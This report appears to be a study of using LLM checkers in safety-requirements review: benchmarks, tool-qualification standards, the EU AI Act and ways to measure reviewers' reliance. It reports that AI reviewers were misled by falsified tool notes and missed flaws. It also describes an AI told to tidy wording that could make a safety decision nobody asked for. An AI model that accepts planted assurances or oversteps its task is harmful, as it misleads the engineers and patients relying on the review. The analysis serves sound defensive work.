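The best evidence for doing so comes from code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, published in October 2026, tested AI agents that worked alone and could open files and run code. The researchers collected 1,000 past changes, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs in their comments, and the other half were found only after the project had accepted the change. The researchers did not tell the agents that there was a bug to find, and they counted a success only if an agent's five most serious comments included the bug.

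The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of the ones they had missed. A review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. A Claude model released about five months earlier found 47.7% of the bugs.

An agent that catches nearly two-thirds of the defects human reviewers miss, for three dollars, is a serious alternative to them. A company could run it on every draft, while nurses and engineers might meet only twice in a project. The reviewers could instead spend their time testing real pumps on real wards, which might reveal more missing conditions than rereading the text. Removing the reviewer would also prevent people from being falsely reassured by the signature of someone who only approved the tool's list. The tool will probably keep improving, while the median human inspection shows no such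 trend.

For some defects, this argument is already convincing. It is much weaker for missing safety requirements.

People still found bugs that the agent missed. The paper reports that people alone found 50% of the bugs, the best agent alone found 71.9%, and the two together found 82.1%. The researchers took half of the bugs from reviewers' comments, so the 50% doesn't measure human skill. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the agent found, which assumes that people and the agent search separately and that every bug either one finds is kept. Under those ideal conditions, human review added about ten points to the agent's result. The paper also reports that people were comparatively bad at catching severe bugs. But severe bugs that escape review are more likely to cause trouble and get reported, so the data may contain more of them than of the minor bugs that escaped.

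The agents also did worse when the bug depended on something outside the changed lines. Their performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from two large private projects than on changes from open-source projects. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private ones. This difference explained a fifth of the performance gap. The most relevant defects for the pump, such as the closed door, can't be seen in the text, or often anywhere in the document.

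The benchmark unavoidably excludes bugs that nobody noticed, so the 71.9% covers only defects that people found by reading the code or using the program. Users cannot report what is missing from a specification until the company has built the pump.

The paper supports full automation only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For consequential changes, it recommends that a person keep the final decision.

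### Errors that AI checkers share

A company might try to replace the nurse with several AI checkers. As with teams of human inspectors, this works only if the checkers miss different defects.

In a test reported in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, one run of the model GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. If three such runs missed bugs independently, together they would miss only 0.344<sup>3</sup> of them and find about 96%. When another agent merged the results of three runs, the merged results included only 68.0% of the bugs. Five runs reached 70.4%, at more than five times the cost of one. Runs of the same model evidently miss many of the same bugs, though some of the shortfall may come from the merging agent, which could have dropped correct findings or ranked them below the top five.

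Using models from different companies didn't help. Three candidate reviews drawn from a pool of GPT and Claude models found 66.8%, slightly less than three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol alone. This was one test with one way of merging reviews, and a different mix of models might do better. Still, buyers shouldn't assume that reviews are independent because the models come from different companies.

The risk is greater when one model both writes and reviews the requirements. A model that overlooked the closed door while drafting the alarm requirement has no new information when it reviews the draft. It may also take the draft's description of itself as accurate. In one of the code reviews, every model approved a faulty condition because the comment beside it and the author's summary both described what the code was supposed to do, not what it did. Specifications are full of similar statements. If the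 alarm section opens with "These requirements ensure that staff are aware of every interruption", an AI reviewer may assume this is true.

Another kind of shared error arises when one automated check passes its conclusions to another. *Trusting the Tool*, also from October 2026, gave AI models short programs to check for security flaws, along with notes from a code analysis tool. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either to report a necessary safety check that the code didn't make (a false assurance) or to report that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The study covered 16,572 reviews by 11 model configurations from four companies.

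False assurances reduced the share of flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. But when the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Some models resisted false assurances, usually because they reported almost everything as flawed.

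Suppose the pump maker's first tool reports that every hazard has a requirement to control it, and an LLM then reviews the specification using that report. If the first tool is wrong about the alarm, the LLM may well repeat the mistake, and the company will have two automated approvals based on the same error.

The obvious remedies were unreliable. Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified claims raised detection by 18 points in the first trial, but by less than eight on new programs, which could have been chance. Having a model review the code before it saw the notes, as in the person-first approach, raised detection by only about five points. Verifying every claim in a separate step worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on programs it had not seen before, though the gain for another model was half as large and could have been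 chance. All the programs were single functions taken out of context, and the researchers had invented the false notes, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a real chain of requirements tools.

A nurse has blind spots too, but they have a different source from the tool's, because a nurse's knowledge of wards does not depend on what anyone has written down. For a safety review, this difference matters more than whether the nurse finds more or fewer defects overall than the tool does.

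### When each arrangement is the best choice

AI alone is the best choice for a kind of defect if the tool has outperformed people at finding it in the company's own documents, and if a miss would do little harm or be caught at a later step. Duplicate numbers and inconsistent units are good candidates. A vague time limit is also easy to find, but choosing a specific one requires someone who knows how long a patient can wait.

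Running the AI first makes sense if it also finds more of the serious defects than a person would, or if nobody has time to read everything. A nurse who has time for only 60 of the pump's 400 requirements and picks them at random would find about two of the 40 defects. The same nurse, checking the tool's 60 reports, would confirm up to 30. But the company may have created the shortage of time itself, because fast drafting made the review look slow. Running the AI first is also reasonable when at least one person still reads everything, as in the MASAI trial, where a radiologist read every scan.

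Independent review suits requirements where one missed defect could kill someone and where people and the tool are likely to miss different things. It requires a complete human reading, plus time to merge the two lists of findings. The merge needs a rule against casually deleting findings, because a tired reviewer will be tempted to strike out the AI's unfamiliar ones. Even with only one expert available, this arrangement makes the most of both searches, so it should be the default for the pump's alarm section.

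Having reviewers list problems first and then show the AI their list is useful when the team wants a critic. After a nurse has written down what could go wrong on a ward, an LLM can build on the list by suggesting problems with home use or power cuts. The AI will stay closer to the nurse's thinking than it would without the list, so this works best in addition to a separate AI run on the document alone. The effort is wasted if reviewers revise their first answers as rarely as Fogliato's radiologists did.

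Limiting the AI to clerical work is the right choice until someone has tested it on the defects that matter. In Siddique's formula, this arrangement can never beat the person alone, because the formula leaves out the time saved. If the person spends that time reading, their recall has to rise only from 85% to a little over 86% to make up for the AI's errors. Deciding what counts as clerical is difficult. An AI told to "tidy up the wording" could change "promptly" to "within 30 seconds", which is a safety decision nobody asked it to make.

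Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity instead of one for the whole project. The pump maker could let the tool check numbering on its own and run it first on the packaging section. For the alarm section, the company could give the nurse a clean copy and a free morning to review it, and withhold the tool's report until the nurse has handed in a list of defects.

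## What do safety standards and regulators require when a tool takes over part of a review?

The main safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment all include some form of tool qualification. A company that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it must first produce evidence that the tool is good enough for the job. Safety engineers had this rule long before LLMs existed.

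### DO-178C and DO-330 in aviation

According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), aviation authorities such as those of the US, Europe and Canada approve commercial airborne software based mainly on the DO-178C standard. It covers development from planning and requirements to testing, and sorts software into levels from A to E. As *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) explains, a failure at level A could be catastrophic, while a failure at level E has no effect on safety.

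Under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate one of the standard's processes without verifying the tool's output. These three uses closely match the three forms of over-automation, since dropping the nurse eliminates the human search, cutting the nurse's hours reduces it, and having the nurse approve the tool's list automates it. The company must show that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, which is close to Berry's test of whether a tool has higher recall than people.

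A requirements checker's output includes which requirements it did not report, and vetting the ones it reported leaves that part unverified. Vetting alone therefore shouldn't exempt the checker from qualification, though a company could easily misread the condition about verifying the output to mean that it does.

A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool at one of five levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. For level A software, the level depends on what the tool could do wrong:

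| What the tool could do wrong | Qualification level |
|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 |
| Miss an error, when the company also uses its results to justify cutting other checks or development steps | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 |

A tool that only checks requirements would normally need TQL-5, the least strict tool qualification level. That level is reasonable for a tool that looks for coding errors, since later tests may catch what it misses. It is less reasonable for a tool that checks requirements, because most later tests compare the software with those requirements. If the requirements omit an alarm at the nurses' station, the software can pass all of those tests without sounding one there.

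*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that the company using a tool is fully responsible for qualifying it, and that the qualification holds only for a specific application. The supplier can help with a "qualification kit", which may include test reports and a description of what the tool does. But a kit showing that the tool is good at finding vague words doesn't qualify it to look for missing conditions.

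### Classifying an LLM checker under ISO 26262

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which requires them to evaluate how far a tool could introduce errors that compromise safety, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes. Under Part 8 of the standard, the company first rates the tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise.

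The company then rates how likely it is to prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. TD1 means a high degree of confidence that it will, TD2 a medium degree, and TD3 anything lower. The two ratings together determine a tool confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3. Despite the name, a higher level means that the company has less reason to trust the tool's output and needs more evidence. At TCL1, it does not have to qualify the tool. As *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) summarises the rule, the company must qualify a tool that could affect safety unless it detects the tool's dangerous failures systematically and comprehensively.

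Suppose a car maker uses an LLM to check the requirements for its electric windows. One requirement is that a closing window must stop when it meets an obstacle. The window should also reopen, because otherwise a child's arm could stay trapped, but the requirement omits this and the LLM reports no problems.

The LLM's tool impact is TI2 because it can leave a dangerous error undetected. If safety engineers then read every requirement in full, the company can argue that they will very probably catch what the LLM missed. That gives a tool error detection level of TD1 and therefore a tool confidence level of TCL1, so the company can use the LLM without qualifying it.

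Now suppose that the company drops the full reading. The engineers check only the LLM's reports, or nobody checks anything. Tests will confirm that the window stops, as the requirement demands. With no later step likely to reveal the missing requirement, the rating is TD3, which gives TCL3. (Trials of the finished car might reveal the problem. That could justify TD2, but the company would still have to qualify the tool.)

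| What people do after the LLM has run | Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level | Must the company qualify the LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every requirement | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| Check only the LLM's reports | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |
| Nothing | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |

The LLM is the same in all three rows. The result depends entirely on what the company claims people will catch, and if that claim is accepted, the company avoids the cost of qualifying the tool.

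ISO 26262 doesn't set a numerical threshold for "a high degree of confidence", but a median inspection that finds 30% of defects hardly qualifies. Adding an LLM could weaken the engineers' own checking, even if the company's review was acceptable before. Skitka's students with an automated aid kept only about 61% of their ability to notice what it missed. If the engineers' attention suffered as much, they would catch about 18 of every 100 defects that the LLM missed, instead of 30.

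Results from a flight simulator can't be used to predict exactly how much worse a car maker's reviewers will do, but ISO 26262 recommends the more cautious rating when the right one is unclear. Given the evidence about automation bias, a company should not claim TD1 for a review that starts from the LLM's report unless it has measured what its reviewers catch. The claim is easier to defend if the reviewers submit their own findings before they see the report, although they might still search less carefully because they know the LLM will run.

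The claim can also stop being true during the project. A company may write in its plan that engineers will read every requirement, and classify the LLM as TCL1 on that basis. If a manager later cuts the review from ten days to two, the LLM should be reclassified, but the manager may not know that the classification depended on the review schedule.

### The tool classes of IEC 61508

ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the running software, even indirectly. T2 tools test or verify the work, so they can miss defects but can't create them. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the running software. Companies must assess how much they rely on each T2 or T3 tool and how it might fail, but they don't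 have to do this for T1 tools.

The standard's examples of T1 include requirements support tools that don't generate code. This made sense in 2010, when the current edition appeared and such tools mostly stored and organised requirements. A company could now cite the example to classify an LLM checker as T1 and not assess it. T2 fits better because the company uses the checker to find defects, and the checker can miss them.

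If the LLM also rewrites requirements, even T2 may be too lenient. When it changes "promptly" to "within 30 seconds" and a programmer programs the pump accordingly, the LLM's output has contributed indirectly to the software, which meets the definition of T3. The company therefore has to classify each use of an LLM separately.

### Why an LLM is hard to qualify

One way to qualify a tool is to test it on examples with known answers. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* describes researchers who did this for an existing tool and argued that they had to demonstrate its accuracy only on a subset of possible cases. That is reasonable for conventional software, which normally gives the same answer each time, but Claude Opus 4.7's recall on the space station requirements varied widely from run to run.

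DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, which always produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration later took the less strict view that a tool's output could vary if the company could show that every possible variation was correct. This might cover a program that lists the same defects in a different order each time, but it would not cover one that reports a missing alarm in only some runs.

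A company could instead qualify an LLM statistically. If the LLM's true recall is *r*, the chance that it finds all of *n* independent test defects is *r*<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%, the company needs 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> to be 0.05 or less, so the LLM must find all 59 of 59 test defects. If one miss is allowed, it must find 92 of 93. To show recall of at least 99% with the same confidence, it must find all 299 of 299.

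All of these defects would have to be of the kind the company wants the LLM to find. Most companies could collect 59 vague words in an afternoon, but few could list 59 missing safety conditions from their past projects. The LLMs in the published tests would also miss one long before the 59th defect. An LLM with a recall of 47% can still be useful, but that recall doesn't justify qualifying it as a replacement for the search.

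Under IEC 61508, companies must qualify new versions of a tool, though they can reuse earlier evidence if they show that the changes don't matter. The supplier of a conventional tool can list what changed in the program, but nobody can list everything that an LLM does differently after retraining, so the company has to repeat the test. ISO 26262 also lets companies qualify some tools based on successful past use, but only for the version they used.

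A company can avoid unannounced updates by downloading an LLM and running a fixed copy on its own computers. Keeping the settings fixed also removes most of the variation between runs. But the company then misses improvements, which can be as large as those of the Claude models on the space station requirements. A fixed copy also repeats its mistakes, so if it overlooks the closed door once, it will probably do so every time it reads the same specification.

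### Rules on who must approve a specification

Some regulations require a person to approve a document, whatever tools the company used. Under the US drug rule 21 CFR 211.22, a drug maker must have a quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting all specifications and procedures that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, so Purolea could not use AI-written specifications that its quality unit had not reviewed.

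The rule makes someone responsible for each specification but doesn't require that person to read it in any particular way. A quality unit that approves a specification after looking only at a tool's list of defects may have complied with the rule's wording, even if nobody searched the rest of the specification.

The infusion pump is a medical device, so different rules apply. Since February 2026, the FDA's regulation for device makers has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Under that standard, design requirements must be complete, unambiguous and consistent with each other, and somebody must review and approve them. Design reviews must include representatives of the functions concerned and other specialist staff, but the company decides whether these include a nurse.

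ISO 13485 also requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality management system. They must do this before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. This seems to cover an LLM that forms part of a required review. If so, the pump maker has to test its checker, though it decides how thoroughly.

The European Commission's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing, known as Annex 22 and published for consultation in July 2025, went further. The draft excluded LLMs from critical uses and made qualified staff responsible for checking their output in other uses. It required the AI models it allowed in critical uses to perform at least as well as the process they replaced. If a company tested a model less because a person would make the final decision, it would have to monitor that person's performance as it would for any other manual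 process. Annex 22 doesn't apply to pumps, but this condition would address the weakness in the ISO 26262 example, where the company can simply assert that people will catch the tool's mistakes.

Guidance from aviation and nuclear regulators is less directly useful, because it mostly concerns AI that helps run an aircraft or a plant. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed specifications in November 2025 for AI that assists people or works alongside them. In 2024, nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the US published joint principles under which the care needed depends on an AI system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. A requirements checker has little autonomy, but its failure can be as serious as a failure of the system whose requirements it checks.

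TS 22440, a specification now in preparation, addresses requirements checkers more directly. It builds on its predecessor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. That report describes risks and methods, including for AI that helps to design and develop safety functions, while TS 22440 will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 of the new specification covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. The earlier report's scope did not include "verify", and reviewing requirements is a form of verification.

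DIN gives the same scope for Part 2, which offers guidance. Part 3 contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Companies will have to use TS 22440 with the existing safety standards, so it won't replace the classifications in ISO 26262 or IEC 61508.

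### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output.

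Awareness of automation bias is a weak defence against missed defects, since training about it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's second experiment. Being able to override the tool doesn't help either when it has reported nothing. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This guards against false matches but doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone.

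The AI Act makes the provider, which supplies the system, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of naming the bias in the Act and concludes that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. In a requirements review, a warning from the provider does not change how long the nurse has to read or whether the tool's report comes first, because the pump maker decides both.

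Article 14 probably does not apply to an internal requirements checker, because the checker is unlikely to count as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of a product. An AI in the pump that detects blockages could qualify, but a checker that stays on an engineer's computer doesn't become part of the pump.

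A checker that misses the closed door might still count as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, includes AI systems in that category if their failure would endanger health and safety. It exempts AI used for quality control, but only for aspects unrelated to safety, so the exemption wouldn't cover a safety review. However, the amended definition still begins with "a component of a product or of an AI system", and office software is hard to fit within that wording. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, and the final version could settle the question.

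The checker might become high-risk if the company used it to judge its staff, because Annex III includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Article 14 could therefore apply to the tool if it scored the nurse on the number of defects found, but not if it only searched the alarm requirements.

Article 14 has not yet taken effect, even for high-risk systems. Under the amended Act, it will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products and their safety components from 2 August 2028. It was delayed partly because technical standards were lacking. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of its October 2026 update, they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

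Companies that use AI, whether or not it is high-risk, already have a more modest duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", though the amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A pump maker could meet this duty with a course on the checker's limitations. The course would be worth giving, but it would not replace a full reading.

*How reliance on GenAI might limit human creativity and critical thinking* (Cabrero-Daniel, 2025) compared the AI Act with reported risks of using generative AI in requirements work. It found gaps where the rules were written without a particular use in mind, and others caused by vague wording, exceptions or provisions that had not yet taken effect. Such gaps can be wide. The only EU rule that names automation bias, for example, probably doesn't cover the requirements checker.

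### Qualifying the tool or the whole workflow

Tool qualification produces evidence about the software, but the number of defects left in a specification also depends on the people who use the tool. If a nurse reviewing the specification notices fewer missing conditions after reading the tool's report, the tool's test results won't show it. This is the main argument for qualifying the whole workflow, including the tool, the reviewers, the order in which they work and the time they have.

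The experiments on trace matrices and code review support this argument, because a company that tested only the software would not have predicted their results. Siddique's model also supports it, though its numbers are invented.

The case for qualifying the tool rather than the whole workflow is mostly practical. A supplier can run the same test for a hundred customers, and an auditor can repeat it. A workflow has no version number, and its results may change when an experienced reviewer leaves or a deadline moves, so nobody can say exactly when the old evidence stopped being valid. Testing people is also expensive, because a reliable result can require dozens of reviewers. And a workflow can pass its test with a bad tool if an excellent nurse finds everything the tool misses, in which case the company discovers how bad the tool is only after the nurse has left.

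The evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. If nobody searches after the tool, the review can find no more than the tool finds, so testing the tool is enough to show whether it can replace people. If the company claims that people will catch what the tool misses, it needs evidence of how well those people do so when working with that tool. ISO 26262 requires evidence when the tool works alone, but generally accepts a reasoned argument when the company relies on people to catch its misses. A pump maker that wants to go beyond the standards would test the tool alone on duplicate numbers and inconsistent units, and test the nurse and the tool together on the alarm section.

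## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still find defects?

The pump maker's review form looks much the same whether the nurse searches the whole specification or only checks the tool's list, and the author closes every comment either way. If the review takes fewer hours, a manager may count that as a saving. The nurse may also agree with the tool more often, but the agreement rate covers only the defects the tool reported, and Lubos and colleagues found that it rises when people copy the tool.

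Some companies set a minimum number of defects per page, so that a low count exposes a careless review. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues warn that inspectors may then stop once they have found enough defects to pass. Inspectors with an AI tool can reach the minimum by accepting the defects it lists.

To find out whether people still search, a company has to look at defects that the tool did not report.

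### Planting known defects

A seeded defect is one that somebody plants in a document to see whether reviewers find it. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the idea for software testing in 1972. If reviewers find 14 of 20 seeded defects, their recall is 70%, but 20 is a small sample. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of roughly 48% to 85%:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

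Here *p* is the share found (0.70), *n* is the number of seeds (20), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range. If the team found only ten of 20 seeds next time, the drop could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 70% to 50%, the company would need about 93 seeds in each test.

The total score can also conceal poor performance on one kind of defect. If ten of the seeds were vague words and ten were missing conditions, reviewers could score 14 out of 20 by finding all the vague words but only four of the missing conditions. The company should therefore count each kind separately. These separate counts give only rough estimates, since finding four out of ten is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 17% to 69%.

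Mills used seeded defects to estimate how many real ones remained. If reviewers found 70% of the seeded defects and 21 real ones, and both kinds were equally hard to find, there were 30 real defects and nine remain. But if the real defects were harder to find and reviewers caught only half of them, there were 42 and 21 remain. Briand and colleagues cite critics of the method who argued that seeded defects are much easier to find than real ones.

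A recent test of AI reviewers supports the critics. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models whether computer chip designs contained a bug. On the same 42 designs, the models missed real bugs (mostly mistakes by other AI models) in 28 of 504 checks, but missed bugs planted by software in only nine of 504. This is possibly because a planted bug changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that looks right. People may respond differently, but a company should still base the defects it plants on real ones that earlier reviews missed.

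To test whether reviewers find defects the tool misses, the company can run the tool on the seeded document several times and drop any seed it reports. Missing conditions are easy to plant by deleting a sentence. If the pump's specification now requires an alarm at the nurses' station, the company can delete that requirement and any references to it, then see whether a reviewer asks who will hear the bedside alarm. Changing the battery life from 60 minutes to 30 tests whether anyone compares the figures with what happens on a ward.

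The main danger of planting defects to test reviewers is that one ends up in a real pump. One person outside the review team should therefore plant them in a separate review copy, never in the master document that engineers build from. This person keeps a private list of each planted defect's location, type and original wording, and reveals it as soon as the reviewers have handed in their findings. The author then corrects only the real defects in the master. Before the company releases the master, the person who planted the defects checks that it contains none of the planted wording and that every requirement deleted from the review copy is still there.

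Too many seeds would distort the result. In the pump example, the tool left ten defects in 400 requirements. Twenty seeds would triple the number of defects to find. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so reviewers would do better in the test than in their normal work. Four seeds in each of five reviews would give the same total with less distortion.

A company can also alter the AI's output instead of the document. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose secretly adding mistakes to AI advice to see whether people notice, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. That tests for commission errors. To test for omission errors, a requirements team could remove a real defect from the tool's report and see whether the reviewer still finds it. No defect has to be planted, and the person running the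 drill restores the item afterwards. But because the tool can find this defect, the drill shows only whether people still read the requirements the tool did not report, not whether they would think of a missing condition.

Hunter and colleagues note that unannounced drills are the most realistic, but drills in a separate training exercise are safer. They recommend debriefing people afterwards and watching for anxiety or excessive distrust of good advice. They have not tested the drills, but they outline a trial with about 150 medical students.

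### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Many airports routinely test screeners with fake threats. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the fakes must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

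In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on the fakes predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

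A screener had to see about 100 fakes before the score reached a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Even that held only if the fakes were hard enough for screeners to miss more than one in ten. Decisions about individuals call for a reliability of at least 0.8. Buser and colleagues found that reliability grew as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has

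*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 fake bombs, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. A nurse who sees 20 seeds a year would need more than eight years to reach 170, even if seeds in requirements worked as well as fake bombs. The pump maker can therefore use seeds to judge its review process, but not to rank individual reviewers.

Unrealistic fakes also inflate scores. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 screeners at an airport rated 600 of the fake images and considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners at that airport found 88% of the fakes, which probably overstates how many real threats they would find. Reviewers can also recognise a seeded defect in a specification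 as fake, for instance if the numbering jumps from 211 to 213 where the keeper deleted a requirement.

Neither airport study compared screening with and without fake threats, so they do not show that the fakes improve detection. Laboratory studies give some reason to think they could. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers mixed in known ones and gave feedback on them. But the benefit depended on how closely the known targets matched the rare ones. Eye tracking showed that people looked more for the features of the planted targets but did not inspect more items. A company that plants only vague words may therefore make its reviewers better at finding vague words but not other defects.

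Chen and Howe (2016) reported less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared having two people read each image with having one person read each image plus many extra images containing fake targets. Both methods took about the same total effort. When the targets were shapes that resembled tumours, the fakes led people to report more of the real targets but also raise more false alarms, and did not convincingly improve their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets. That trade might be acceptable in a safety review, since rejecting a false report usually takes little time.

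An organisation also has to use the results. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the agency responsible for airport screening had incomplete data on its fake threats for every year from 2009 to 2014, and had not analysed the data nationally. Pass rates in one of the agency's covert testing programmes were probably too high, and it hired a contractor to check them independently. In 2008, GAO had found that one of the agency's offices did not systematically record why screeners failed covert tests. A pump maker that records only "14 of 20" would have the same problem, because it also needs to know whether a reviewer skipped the page, ran out of time, or read the requirement and saw nothing wrong.

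### Estimating what is left from two lists

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two reviewers. Suppose one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If that reviewer finds half of all defects, the 15 must be half of 30. In general, if the reviewers find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> defects and share *m*, the estimated total is

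*n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *m* = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different defects (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain.

Now suppose that both reviewers start from the same AI report. They find 20 and 17 defects, with 14 on both lists. The formula gives 20 × 17 ÷ 14, or about 24. They have found 23 different defects, so only about one seems to remain. If the document contains 30, they have missed seven. In the formula, a large overlap means that few defects are left, which holds only if the reviewers work independently. Here the lists overlap because both people accepted the tool's findings.

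The company can partly correct the estimate by leaving out the findings that came from the AI's report. Suppose 12 of the 14 shared defects came from it. One reviewer found eight defects outside the report and the other found five, with two in common, so the estimate is 8 × 5 ÷ 2 = 20 defects outside the report. The reviewers found 11 of these, so nine remain. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples, (*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1)(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1, gives 17, so six remain. Neither figure is precise with only two shared defects. Both may also be too low, because the report could have drawn the two reviewers to the same pages.

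Capture-recapture has a mixed record even without AI. Briand and colleagues tested it on NASA professionals' inspections of requirements documents with known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find, had a median error of 5% to 16%. Walia and Carver (2008) tested it on requirements from student projects in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*. Their estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still helped to decide whether a document needed another inspection.

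A rough estimate of the total number of defects may be enough to decide whether to inspect a document again. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects under 48 sets of conditions. The simulated team inspected again if it seemed to have found less than a set share of the defects, either 57% or 70%. With the small-sample formula, this worked better than never inspecting again. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects (67%), but an estimate of the total that is 20% too low makes this look like 83%. The company would then be right to accept the document if its threshold were 57%, but wrong if it were 70%.

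There is little evidence about capture-recapture from everyday use. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most studies had evaluated the method and that reports of companies applying it were still needed.

Capture-recapture also can't count defects that neither reviewer can find. If two programmers find the same vague words, the estimate of remaining defects is zero, even if the alarm requirement still doesn't account for closed doors. A nurse and a programmer would look for different things and share few findings, so the estimate would be much too high. The method suits two reviewers with similar knowledge, and one kind of defect at a time.

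### Reviews without AI

A company can also choose a tenth of its specification sections at random, have a reviewer read them in full without the tool's report, and compare the results with those of the ordinary review. Reviewers will know this is a test and may try harder, so it shows whether they can still find defects unaided, while seeded defects in ordinary reviews show whether they do so on a normal day. If reviewers do well without the tool and badly with it, the company needs to change how they work. If they do badly both times, more hours may not help, and the company needs to train them or use different reviewers.

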